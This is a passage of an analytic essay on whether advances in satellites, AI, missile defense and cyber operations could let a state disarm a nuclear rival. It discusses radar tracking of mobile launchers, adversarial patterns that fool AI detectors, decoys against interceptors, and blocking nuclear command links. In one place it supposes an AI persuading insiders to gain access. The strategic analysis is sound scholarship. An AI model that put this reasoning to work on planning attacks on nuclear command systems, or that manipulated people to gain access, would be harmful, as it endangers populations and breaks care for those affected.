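In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites that could track mobile missile launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran's summary, the most capable design had 21 large satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build, plus a similar amount to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area in 1-meter detail 20% to 40% of the time. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast vehicles 40% to 67% of the time in its moving-target mode.

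Imaging an area 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites at 1-meter resolution, or 300 at 10-centimeter resolution. Each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion. Even 300 satellites would have left launchers unobserved a quarter of the time, which is plenty of time for a crew to move unseen if it knows when the gaps will come.

In 2007, Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, examined the threat to China's mobile missiles and concluded that American efforts to track them with space-based radar were uncertain at best. His conclusion may not apply to a constellation of hundreds or thousands of satellites, since the Congressional Budget Office's most capable design that year had only 21. But a larger constellation would still have to distinguish one truck from another.

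In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated several satellite constellations, calculated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and worked out how many warheads it would take to cover the area where it could be. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found that defenders could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so he doubted that it would threaten mobile missiles in practice.

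In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that existing studies vastly underestimate how hard these missiles are to track. These studies implicitly assume that crews won't operate their launchers in the way that best avoids detection. This is a serious problem for any model based on how launchers behave in peacetime, when crews have little reason to use their best methods.

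The cost estimates in these studies are probably out of date, because radar satellites have become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram ones for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as one of CBO's large satellites, but they think hundreds or thousands of small ones could provide persistent coverage. At that ratio, matching CBO's 21 satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10.5 billion to $21 billion to build. The comparison is rough, because a small antenna also makes slow vehicles harder to detect, but a superpower could afford a constellation of this size.

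### American plans in late 2026

The United States used to track ground vehicles with JSTARS, a fleet of 16 radar aircraft it has since retired. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon of the Space Force said at a February 2026 panel that the fleet's overseas detachments could watch an area twice the size of West Virginia (Air & Space Forces Association, *Moving Target Indications from Space*, 2026). He said the replacement satellites will provide global coverage around the clock "when we're at end state," but didn't say when that would be.

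The official date for the first satellites dedicated to GMTI is 2028. In August 2025 another Space Force general said they would launch within a year, but the service corrected her, saying that the satellites due sooner could help with GMTI but were mainly for other missions (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Space Force is using radars and optical sensors already in orbit to experiment with the technology and work out how to use the new constellation (Defense News, 2025).

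The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, has been launching a large constellation. The first launch was in May 2024 and the 15th was on November 22, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRO Launches NROL-136 Spy Satellites From Vandenberg* (2026). The agency doesn't disclose how many satellites each rocket carries, but *NRO Sends Third 2026 Architecture Mission Into Orbit With NROL-179 Launch* (Jamison, 2026) puts the total in the hundreds. The constellation includes optical, radar and relay satellites, according to an NRO statement in Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches intelligence-gathering satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office* (2026).

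No satellite dedicated to the Space Force's GMTI mission is therefore publicly known to be in orbit. But Dan Stewart of the NRO told the February panel that his agency could extract a lot of moving-target information from satellites already in orbit, and that it would launch a demonstration of ground tracking later in 2026. Outsiders can't tell how well either works, so American tracking could be years ahead of the public schedule.

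Recent budgets suggest that GMTI has moved beyond research. The Space Force requested more than $1 billion for GMTI research in fiscal 2026. Congress provided $719 million of that and moved another $189.5 million into buying satellites, according to Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account*. Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI* reports that the service asked for $1 billion to buy GMTI satellites in fiscal 2027 and more than $7 billion for satellites that track aircraft.

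The aircraft-tracking program shows how quickly such a schedule can change. American officials used to expect these satellites in the 2030s, according to TWZ. The first ones launched in September 2026, and SpaceX has a $4.16 billion contract to field a working constellation by 2028. Stewart considers aircraft harder to track than ground vehicles because they move faster and in three dimensions, so the schedule for ground tracking could plausibly move up too. But unlike an aircraft in flight, a ground vehicle can hide under a bridge. The first aircraft-tracking satellites also won't provide global coverage, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* (2026).

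There are also reasons to expect delay. In the late 1990s, the NRO and the Air Force tried to develop satellites that could detect moving targets, in the Discoverer II program, and gave up. GAO's *Space Development Agency Should Be More Realistic and Transparent About Risks* (2026) reports that a related constellation for tracking missiles is at risk of arriving late, and that each batch of its satellites will need replacing after roughly five years. If a fleet of 2,100 small radar satellites lasted as long, maintaining it would require launching 420 a year.

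### What China and Russia have

China is building surveillance satellites quickly. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in late 2024 that it had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. In 2023 it launched a radar satellite into a much higher orbit, where it can observe the same region for many hours a day. Its images reportedly have a resolution of about 20 meters, so a launcher would appear as roughly one pixel. Pimpale expects China to have a tracking constellation at about the same time as the United States, although he notes that Chinese officials have said less about their plans.

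The United States has no road-mobile nuclear missiles, so China wouldn't need such a constellation to disarm it. China could use one against Russia or India, or to watch American bombers and mobile command posts. Russia is much further behind. It launched one Kondor-FKA radar satellite in 2023 and another in 2024, and a few such satellites can't provide anything close to continuous coverage.

### Hunting launchers in Iraq and Iran

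In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 90 modified Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against Scud targets, though many were against factories and fixed sites. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. After the war, an official American survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of the vehicles the aircrews hit appear to have been decoys, fuel tankers or other trucks that looked similar on their sensors. Crews on patrol made 42 sightings but could locate the target well enough to attack it only eight times.

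The hunt may still have helped. Iraq launched fewer missiles for much of the war, perhaps because its crews had to spend more time hiding. Keeping a launcher hidden and silent is a partial success for an attacker in a conventional war, but a splendid first strike requires destroying it.

Israel appears to have done much better against Iran in June 2025, though the evidence comes mostly from Israel itself. On the fourth day of the war, its military said it had destroyed about 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total, and it later claimed to have destroyed about half. Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles over 12 days, most of them in the first few days.

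Outside analysts could see damaged buildings and tunnel entrances in satellite images of Iran's missile bases, but they could not count wrecked launchers across the country. Iran's rate of fire may have fallen because it lost many launchers, because launchers were trapped in blocked tunnels, or because it was saving missiles. Even if Israel's claim is right, half of the launchers survived, and Iran was still firing on the morning of the ceasefire.

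The United States fought Iran again in 2026, and indirect evidence suggests that Iran's launchers remained a problem. Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems* reports a CBO estimate that the United States had lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. This doesn't show how many launchers survived, because one launcher can fire repeatedly and the figure covers more than one conflict.

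Iraq and Iran were also easier cases than Russia or China would be. In both wars, the attackers controlled much of the sky, so aircraft could wait near likely launch areas and strike within minutes of a sighting. Israel could also use drones over Iran. Gagnon told the February panel that American radar planes would not survive off the coast of China at the start of a war. Against Russia or China, an attacker would have to depend much more on satellites and on missiles with flight times of 20 minutes or more.

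The attackers in Iraq and Iran could also learn from their mistakes, because they had weeks or days and many launchers revealed their positions by firing. In a disarming strike on a nuclear power, a launcher that fires has already retaliated. Iran is also much smaller than China or Russia, and Iraq is smaller still. These wars suggest that a high success rate against dispersed Russian or Chinese launchers is unlikely with existing methods. They are weaker evidence about an attacker that could follow every truck from the moment it left its garrison, since neither Israel nor the coalition could do that.

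### Where AI image analysis helps

Stewart expects data from the new satellites to be overwhelming unless computers learn to recognize targets automatically. AI will probably help most with processing this data. Software can examine every radar image as it arrives, match tracks between satellites, and choose where an optical satellite looks next. It can also use a truck's history. A truck that left a missile garrison at night, traveled with security vehicles and never stopped at a warehouse is much more likely to be a missile launcher than one that merely has the right shape.

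Pimpale is optimistic about identifying launchers by radar because JSTARS could tell tanks from trucks. But tanks have tracks, which produce different radar echoes from wheels, and a missile truck might not differ from a heavy goods truck in this way.

Another difficulty is that launchers are rare, so even accurate software would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among 200,000 heavy trucks. Software that recognizes 99% of the launchers and mistakes one ordinary truck in 1,000 for a launcher would report 99 launchers and 200 false alarms. It would also have a 63% chance of missing at least one launcher, if the misses were independent. More images would help correct errors caused by a poor angle or a bad image, but not errors caused by a truck that looks exactly like a launcher from every angle.

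If the defender added 300 decoys and the software mistook 90% of them for launchers, false alarms would rise from 200 to 470, and only about one in six reported launchers would be real. The defender could also disguise the launchers themselves. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet project to build a mobile missile whose carrier looked just like an ordinary truck and trailer. They think it would have been indistinguishable, in even the sharpest satellite images, from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones on Soviet roads.

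A country could also try to fool the software that looks for its launchers. Researchers have kept a detector from spotting cars in aerial images by placing printed patterns on or around the cars. Geist and Lohn report that at one of the RAND workshops, a group mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could track an enemy's launchers. A group that included a leading expert on AI-generated fakes disagreed, because it thought most machine learning is inherently vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. AI has improved greatly since that discussion in 2017, but it has also become much better at making fakes.

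If 20 of 100 launchers are in tunnels or under covered roads, the software can find at most 80, however accurate it is. Pimpale thinks a defender could cover a few hundred miles of remote road with metal mesh and fabric within months, which would block both radar and cameras. But the attacker could still see the covered road. If one warhead destroys everything within 5 kilometers, about 50 could destroy all the launchers along 500 kilometers of road without the attacker locating any of them. The defender would need a much longer network of covered roads, or tunnels deep enough to survive the explosions.

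The attacker also can't measure these error rates properly in advance. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may not practice with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so software that has performed well for years might fail when the launchers disperse for war. Better AI might guess what a new decoy would look like, but it could not check the guess until the defender used the decoy.

### When continuous tracking could arrive

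Satellites can already show, at least some of the time, whether launchers have left their garrisons. Near-continuous radar coverage of the main roads in Russia and China seems plausible between about 2030 and 2034. This range assumes that the first dedicated satellites launch in 2028, as planned, and that completing the constellation takes two to six years. The NRO took about two years to launch hundreds of satellites, and Starlink took almost six to reach about 7,000.

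A crash program might finish near the start of that range. Starlink launched about 1,200 satellites a year on average. At that pace, 2,100 small radar satellites would take less than two years to launch if factories were ready to build them. Superhuman AI could shorten the design work and improve the software, but a date before 2030 would also require either production to start well before the planned 2028 launch or the NRO's existing satellites to track much better than the public record shows.

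Weapons that can use continuous tracking would probably arrive later than the tracking itself. If the United States began a program in 2028 to build missiles that receive target updates in flight, it might have the first ones in 2032 at the pace of Polaris, or in the late 2030s at the pace of most recent nuclear programs. An attacker could avoid this wait by using many more warheads, but only against a small force or one confined to a few roads.

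The evidence therefore suggests that, sometime between about 2032 and the late 2030s, the United States could become able to destroy most of a dispersed launcher force that relies mainly on movement to survive. There is no well-supported date for destroying nearly all of a force that also uses disguised trucks, good decoys and deep tunnels, because neither more satellites nor faster missiles would solve the problem of identifying the real launchers.

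## Missile defense against the warheads that survive

None of the methods for finding submarines and missile trucks looks likely to find them all, so, as Pimpale argues, an attacker would also have to stop the missiles that survive its first strike. An attacker that can reliably stop ten missiles could miss ten trucks carrying one missile each and still stop every missile they launch.

The attacker has some advantages that an ordinary defender lacks. It chooses when to strike, so its radars and crews are ready. The retaliation would also probably be smaller and less organized than a planned attack. But the attacker must decide to strike before it knows how many missiles will survive or how many its defense will miss.

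### Three phases of flight

A missile fired from North Korea takes about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a group of mostly physicists and engineers, divides such a flight into three phases.

| Phase | How long it lasts | What the defense has to hit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 3–5 minutes | One large rocket with a bright exhaust plume | The interceptor must already be close by |
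| Midcourse: the warhead coasts through space | 20–30 minutes | A warhead among debris and decoys | Telling them apart |
| Terminal: the warhead re-enters the atmosphere | Less than a minute | A very fast warhead | The interceptor must be close to the target |

Boost-phase interception is attractive because one hit can stop everything the missile carries. A missile with five warheads and 50 decoys is one target while its engines burn and 55 targets afterward. But few places are close enough to shoot from. In the study's calculations, even a fast interceptor based just off North Korea's coast could not catch a solid-fuel missile from the north of the country in time to protect Boston. Russia and China are much larger, so they can launch missiles even farther from the nearest ship. Proposals for boost-phase defense therefore usually put the interceptors in orbit.

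Lasers could in principle replace interceptors in this phase. According to the study, a 3-megawatt laser would have to stay on a solid-fuel missile for several seconds, from no more than about 300 kilometers away. The laser now on some US Navy destroyers produces 60 kilowatts, a fiftieth of that power.

### Fifty warheads and a 90% defense

Suppose 50 warheads survive the first strike and the defense has a 90% chance of stopping each one. On average, five get through. As with destroying every hidden launcher, stopping all 50 is much harder than stopping most of them. If the interceptions are independent, the chance is about 0.5%.

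This assumes that the attacker knows which objects are warheads. In space, no air slows light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender can make balloons that look like warheads, or put each warhead inside a balloon so it looks like a decoy.

If each of the 50 warheads travels with nine convincing decoys, the attacker faces 500 objects. If it can engage only 50 of them and has to choose at random, it will aim at five real warheads on average and destroy 4.5, so 45 or 46 will arrive instead of five. To get back to five, it would have to engage all 500 objects.

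AI might tell warheads from decoys by differences that people miss. A thin balloon, for example, cools faster than a warhead and may wobble differently, so software that combined data from several radars and infrared sensors could gradually sort the warheads from the decoys. But a small heater in the balloon could hide the temperature difference. The American Physical Society's study also notes that a country might be able to use indoor tests, which nobody else can watch, to develop balloons that enclose warheads, in which case the attacker's software would have to recognize a disguise it had never seen.

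The defender could also blind the sensors. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers across. The radars the United States now uses to track warheads could not detect objects in or behind the cloud, though higher-frequency radars might detect some of them. Extra interceptors would help little if they could not find targets.

### How the existing American system has performed

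Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. According to the American Physical Society, the system's interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024.

The intercept tests took place under conditions that favored the defense. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor in advance to pick out the warhead.

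Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not identify. If each interceptor had an independent 55% chance of destroying the object, four would succeed 96% of the time, but a design fault could make all four fail together. At four shots per object, a single warhead with nine convincing decoys would use up 40 of the 44 interceptors. The Pentagon plans to add 21 newer interceptors, with the first expected to be ready in 2028.

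Israel's defenses have done better, but against easier targets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* reports a claimed success rate of 80% to 90% for Iron Dome against short-range rockets. In one attack on Israeli air bases, Israeli and American defenses seem to have stopped 60% to 80% of the medium-range missiles. Intercontinental warheads travel more than twice as fast as those missiles. Iron Dome works inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind heavier warheads.

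It is possible to hit an intercontinental warhead. In November 2020, an American ship destroyed one in a test, using an interceptor designed to stop shorter-range missiles. It is harder to distinguish the warhead from other objects and to intercept dozens of warheads at once.

### Why most orbital interceptors are in the wrong place

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it cannot stay above a launch site. The American Physical Society's study estimates that one could reach a slow-burning missile about 1,000 kilometers away. A circle of that radius covers about 0.6% of the Earth's surface, so at any moment nearly all of the interceptors are too far away to reach a given missile.

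The study calculated how many interceptors it would take to have at least one in range of each North Korean missile.

| Missiles launched together | Fire automatically | Allow 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuel | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Stopping solid-fuel missiles takes about four times as many interceptors as stopping liquid-fuel ones, because solid-fuel missiles burn out sooner. In the study, an interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach the liquid-fuel missile and 120 to reach the solid-fuel one. With less time, and some of it spent accelerating, the interceptor can travel only about half as far against the solid-fuel missile, so it covers about a quarter of the area. Truck-mounted missiles in Russia and China use solid fuel.

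The numbers are minimums because they are calculated for interceptors that never fail and missiles that take no evasive action. The system would also leave Alaska and many northern American cities undefended. Its orbits would not pass over Russia's present launch sites, so covering Russia would require different orbits.

The timing of launches matters almost as much as the number of missiles. New interceptors move into range about every 200 seconds, so a defense that could stop one missile could also stop ten if they were launched further apart than that. A first strike that disrupted communications might leave scattered crews firing at different times, making their missiles easier for the attacker to intercept. If a single surviving submarine fired all its missiles within three minutes, they would be much harder to stop.

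In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a national missile defense of the kind President Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 70% of the acquisition cost. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that engaging ten missiles launched almost simultaneously would take 7,800 satellites, at $22 million per satellite. The satellites must orbit so low that the thin air drags them down after about five years, so the country would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year.

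All this would buy a defense against ten missiles in their boost phase, and CBO expected the later layers to have limits too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports CBO's warning that some warheads from a large Russian or Chinese attack could still get through. But after a first strike, the attacker would face a much smaller retaliatory attack.

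### Golden Dome

CBO's estimate stems from an order Trump signed in January 2025, which called for a defense against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. In May 2025, he said the project, now called Golden Dome, would take three years and cost $175 billion.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described a slower plan on September 17, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage will be complete by 2028 and will connect existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea. A second stage, due by 2035, will add technology that is not ready yet, including directed-energy weapons and new sensors.

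Golden Dome's funding is less certain than its planned dates suggest. Guetlein expects to spend about $185 billion through 2035, and Congress had provided roughly $22.9 billion by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. The program had committed 90% of its funding by August, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). Trump asked for about $18 billion more for fiscal 2027, nearly all of it through a special budget bill, but in September the Senate majority leader indicated that the program was unlikely to get this money.

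Guetlein says outside cost estimates are too high because analysts take the price of an old system and "multiply it out," according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He may be right about prices, but CBO has been refused a briefing on the design, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon is planning a cheaper version of the same defense or a much smaller one.

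The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve companies are competing for contracts and prizes worth up to $3.2 billion. In August 2026 Guetlein said all 12 had passed the first milestone, a set of ground tests. But on November 30, Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said that officials had dropped five companies from parts of the competition for doing poorly at that milestone. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but can still compete to build the hardware. Flight tests begin in 2027.

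Guetlein told Congress in April that these space-based weapons might not be part of the program's final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

Independent observers expect little from the first stage. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 system could be the existing interceptors in Alaska with a few additions, such as shorter-range batteries around Washington. According to the American Physical Society's study, building orbital interceptors able to defend against North Korea alone would take a decade or more, which means 2035 at the earliest, counting from Trump's order. Guetlein has promised much more than that for his second stage, which is due the same year.

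### What robot factories could solve

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. If the interceptors are in orbit, that is roughly the minimum needed just to guarantee that one will be in range. The American Physical Society's figures for solid-fuel missiles come to between 1,600 and 3,600 interceptors per missile.

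Even so, mass production could make such a fleet affordable for a superpower. The study assumes that each interceptor weighs about 600 kilograms with its supporting equipment. It estimates that SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $3 million per metric ton to build and launch, which would put each interceptor at $1.8 million. At 3,600 interceptors per missile, a defense against 50 missiles launched together from one region would need 180,000 interceptors, costing $324 billion at Starlink's prices and almost $4 trillion at CBO's $22 million each. Even at the lower price, each added missile would cost far more to intercept than to build.

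Getting the interceptors into orbit would be slower. The fleet would weigh 108,000 tons. If SpaceX's Starship rocket carries the 100 tons per launch that the company expects, launching the fleet would take about one flight a day for three years. The defender could spend those years developing weapons to shoot the interceptors down, or missiles that burn out faster.

Mass-producing interceptors also helps against decoys. With 1,000 ground-based interceptors per missile and four shots at each object, the attacker could engage 250 objects per missile without knowing which ones were real. The defender would have to add more than 250 balloon decoys to each missile, and each balloon takes up space. An attacker could also put short-range interceptors around every city to catch warheads after the atmosphere had stripped away the light decoys.

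Adding interceptors doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. If their software mistakes the balloons that contain warheads for decoys, none of the interceptors will target those balloons. A large fleet can tolerate random failures, but an explosion that blinds the radars or a missile that maneuvers in an unexpected way could defeat most of the fleet at once. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, call space-based interceptors "expensive yet brittle" and argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. AI might make the interceptors much cheaper without making them any less brittle.

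### Weapons that avoid the interceptors

A country that fears missile defense can also retaliate with weapons that fly differently from ordinary ballistic missiles. Russia says its Avangard, a glider that a large missile releases at high speed, has been in service since December 2019. It maneuvers in the upper atmosphere, below the altitudes where midcourse interceptors work. An interceptor in orbit could still hit the missile carrying the glider, so Avangard avoids only part of a layered defense. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glider that first entered orbit, which would let it approach from an unexpected direction.

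Two Russian weapons would avoid interceptors in space. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, so it could fly for a very long time and take a route around air defenses. Russia's top general said that one flew 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours in October 2025, an average of about 930 kilometers an hour. Aircraft and ground-based missiles can shoot down something that slow if defenders detect it. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry its warhead to an enemy coast. President Putin announced a test of it that same month.

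Neither weapon was publicly known to be in regular service at the end of 2025. The *Belgorod*, a submarine built to carry Poseidon, joined the fleet in 2022, and Russia launched a second carrier, the *Khabarovsk*, in November 2025. With so few carriers, Poseidon adds little protection against a surprise attack. It must survive the first strike before it can avoid the defenses, and a carrier in port is as vulnerable as any other submarine there.

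Simpler weapons may be more useful. A surviving submarine could fire ordinary cruise missiles, or approach the coast and fire ballistic missiles on the kind of low path that Pimpale expects the attacker in his scenario to use. Missiles on such a path can travel 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes.

### When such a defense could arrive

A defense that can stop a handful of missiles from one region, if they use few countermeasures, seems plausible from about 2035. AI could bring this forward to early 2031 if it made the ten-year program three times as fast and work began at the end of 2027, the date AI 2027 gives for superintelligence. In AI 2027, new interceptors arrive by 2029, which would require the program to run about five times as fast as planned, even if they arrived at the end of that year.

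There is no well-supported date for when missile defense could stop 50 warheads with good decoys, or the full load of one submarine. Robot factories could supply enough interceptors by the mid-2030s if Pimpale is right about production. But the attacker would also need confidence that its sensors could recognize decoys it had never seen, and tests against its own decoys could not provide that confidence.

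## Cyber access to nuclear command and control

A cyberattack on NC3 might need very few machines, unlike the routes covered so far, which all need large numbers of drones, satellites or interceptors. If software could stop launch orders from reaching a country's missiles, the attacker would not have to find those missiles first, at least while the orders were blocked. Because this route depends more on code and access than on factories, superhuman AI could use it sooner than the others.

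### What the attacker would have to silence

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five tasks that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command and control: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, helping leaders decide, and directing the forces to act. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems that support these tasks, and many ordinary military networks and sensors feed information into them.

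Countries protect nuclear command and control systems partly by keeping the most important links off public networks. Much of the equipment is also old or built for a single purpose, so few outsiders have ever worked with it. Until 2019, a computer system that carries messages to American nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks.

The same order can also travel by landline, satellite and several kinds of radio, and aircraft can relay it if the ground stations are gone. Crews check the order against codes they already hold, and more than one person has to act before anything launches. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. An attacker who controlled a radio link might then block an order but would struggle to forge one. Some governments also arrange in advance what happens if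 their leaders are dead or out of contact. Britain has its letters of last resort, and Russia has a partly automatic system called Perimeter.

An attacker could try to blind this system's warning sensors or block its launch orders. Blinding the sensors might stop a government from launching on warning, but it could still retaliate hours or days later with whatever weapons survived the attack. Blocking the orders could prevent that retaliation too, but only while the block lasted. Fearon expects any such disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. If malware damaged the weapons, repairs might take much longer.

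How long an attacker must block orders depends on how long the other routes take. In the earlier example, 2,000 drones searching one region took between three and 31 days to reach a 95% chance of finding a given submarine, so the attacker would have to block orders for that whole period. A long silence might also lead a British commander to decide it was time to open the prime minister's letter.

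An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation may have to block every communication link, because a single working link could be enough to carry the order. If there are ten independent links and the attacker has a 95% chance of blocking each, it has only about a 60% chance of blocking all ten. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the need to penetrate every defense among the disadvantages of cyber attackers. It also lists needing to succeed only once among their advantages, but this applies more to a spy who wants one secret document than to an attacker who must block every link.

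### Why even a superhuman hacker would need time

An attacker can't send commands to a network it has no connection to, however good it is at finding software flaws. To get access, it may need help from someone who works on the system or supplies its parts, so the operation would depend on recruitment, contracts and maintenance schedules. AI might be very good at persuading people, but it would still have to wait until the person it recruited had physical access to the system.

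An attacker that gains access then has to understand the system. After decades of repairs and additions, the real system may differ from any written description of it. Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole American system during a real crisis. If the country that owns the system can't fully predict how it will behave, a foreign attacker will probably do worse. AI could reconstruct a good deal from scattered documents and intercepted messages, though some facts may not be recorded anywhere.

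An attacker can also lose access. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that a repair, an upgrade or a security check removes a particular foothold. An attacker that needs ten footholds has a 74% chance of keeping them all for one month, and less than a 0.1% chance of keeping them all for two years. It would have to keep replacing the ones it lost, and each replacement would give the defender another chance to notice. Software on an isolated network may also be unable to report back, so the attacker might not know that it had lost a foothold.

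Finally, the attacker must be confident that every link and backup will fail together, on command, and stay down for long enough. It can study each part separately, but it can't test the full attack by switching off a rival's whole nuclear command system.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, is a public example of how long such operations take. The security company Symantec traced the earliest preparations to November 2005 and found a version in use by 2007. Most of the known damage came in late 2009 and early 2010, about four years after the preparations began. Stuxnet had to damage some machines at one site over several months, which is a much smaller task than disabling every link to a nuclear force at the same moment.

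In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) asks why cyberattacks have almost never had the broad, lasting effects that people have predicted for decades. He names three obstacles: attackers struggle to predict the effects of their operations, secrecy rules make it hard for the people involved to work together, and there are too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to make cyberattacks considerably more powerful, mainly by removing the shortage of experts.

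His analysis suggests that AI would shorten some of this work much more than the rest. In a hypothetical four-year operation where half the time is expert work that AI can do 100 times faster, the operation still takes about two years. It would take less if AI also needed fewer attempts at each step, because there would be less waiting. But an intelligence service might already have the access it needs from years of ordinary spying. Most of the waiting would then be over, and AI could shorten nearly everything that remains. Nobody outside a few governments knows whether a service already has this access.

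### What official and independent reviews have found

In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical military computer systems would work under attack from a highly capable state. The military regularly checked its nuclear forces for reliability but had not tested most of the systems from end to end against such an attacker. The board wanted nuclear forces to be protected first.

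This shows that the Pentagon lacked evidence that the systems were safe, not that it had evidence of a way to disable them. The difference matters more to an attacker, who needs to know that an attack will work, than to a defender, who has to plan for the possibility that it could.

Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis reached a similar conclusion for the think tank Chatham House in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018). They thought attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems were relatively likely and becoming more so. Many of the systems date from a time when designers gave little thought to hacking. Much of their concern was about false information, since leaders who can't trust their warning systems might launch by mistake. An attacker trying to disarm a country has reason to worry about that too, because a cyberattack meant to disable its nuclear forces could provoke a launch.

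In October 2010, a launch center in Wyoming lost contact with 50 American long-range missiles for most of an hour because a circuit card was badly fitted. Bruce Blair, a critic of the 2006 claim of American nuclear primacy, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2017 that the investigations that followed had found a weakness hackers could have used to disable such missiles for days or weeks. His account is secondhand, and the government had presumably fixed the problem by the time he wrote.

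The accident supports both sides of the argument. One faulty part cut off about a ninth of America's land-based missiles, which suggests that having many links can give a false sense of security. But officials said that airborne crews could still have launched the missiles, and the fault did not affect the submarines or bombers.

### Whether modernization helps

The United States is replacing much of its NC3, and experts disagree about whether the new equipment will be safer. Old systems have few connections, and few people know how to attack them. But spare parts run out, the engineers who understand them retire, and they may have no way to detect an intruder. New systems can use better encryption and log all activity, but they also contain far more software, which usually means more flaws.

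In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that complexity is the main danger, because users keep asking for extra functions and each one adds code and connections that someone has to defend. He recommends keeping nuclear systems as simple as possible and separating them from systems that also support conventional forces. The US military plans at least one such separation. The satellites that now carry its nuclear orders also serve conventional forces, and the next generation would split these jobs between different satellites.

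Modernization could also make the backups less independent. In the ten-link example, the attacker had a 60% chance of blocking every link. If all ten ran the same new software, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding a flaw that disabled it would have a 95% chance of blocking them all. A defender could avoid this by keeping some of the old equipment or by having different companies build the replacements, at extra cost.

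A nuclear state's own use of AI could also create weaknesses. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3, but he considers it almost certain that AI will enter the systems around it. Leaders might then unknowingly rely on information that AI had shaped, and an adversary could try to manipulate that AI. He mainly worries that a country would misunderstand a crisis and use nuclear weapons by mistake. Misleading a government this way is easier than preventing it from retaliating, so this danger could arrive well before the ability to disarm a nuclear state.

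### "A splendid first cyber strike"

Mitre told the US Senate in March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon." His example was an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's defenses that it enabled a "splendid first cyber strike." Readers could easily take this phrase as a claim about nuclear weapons because it echoes "splendid first strike."

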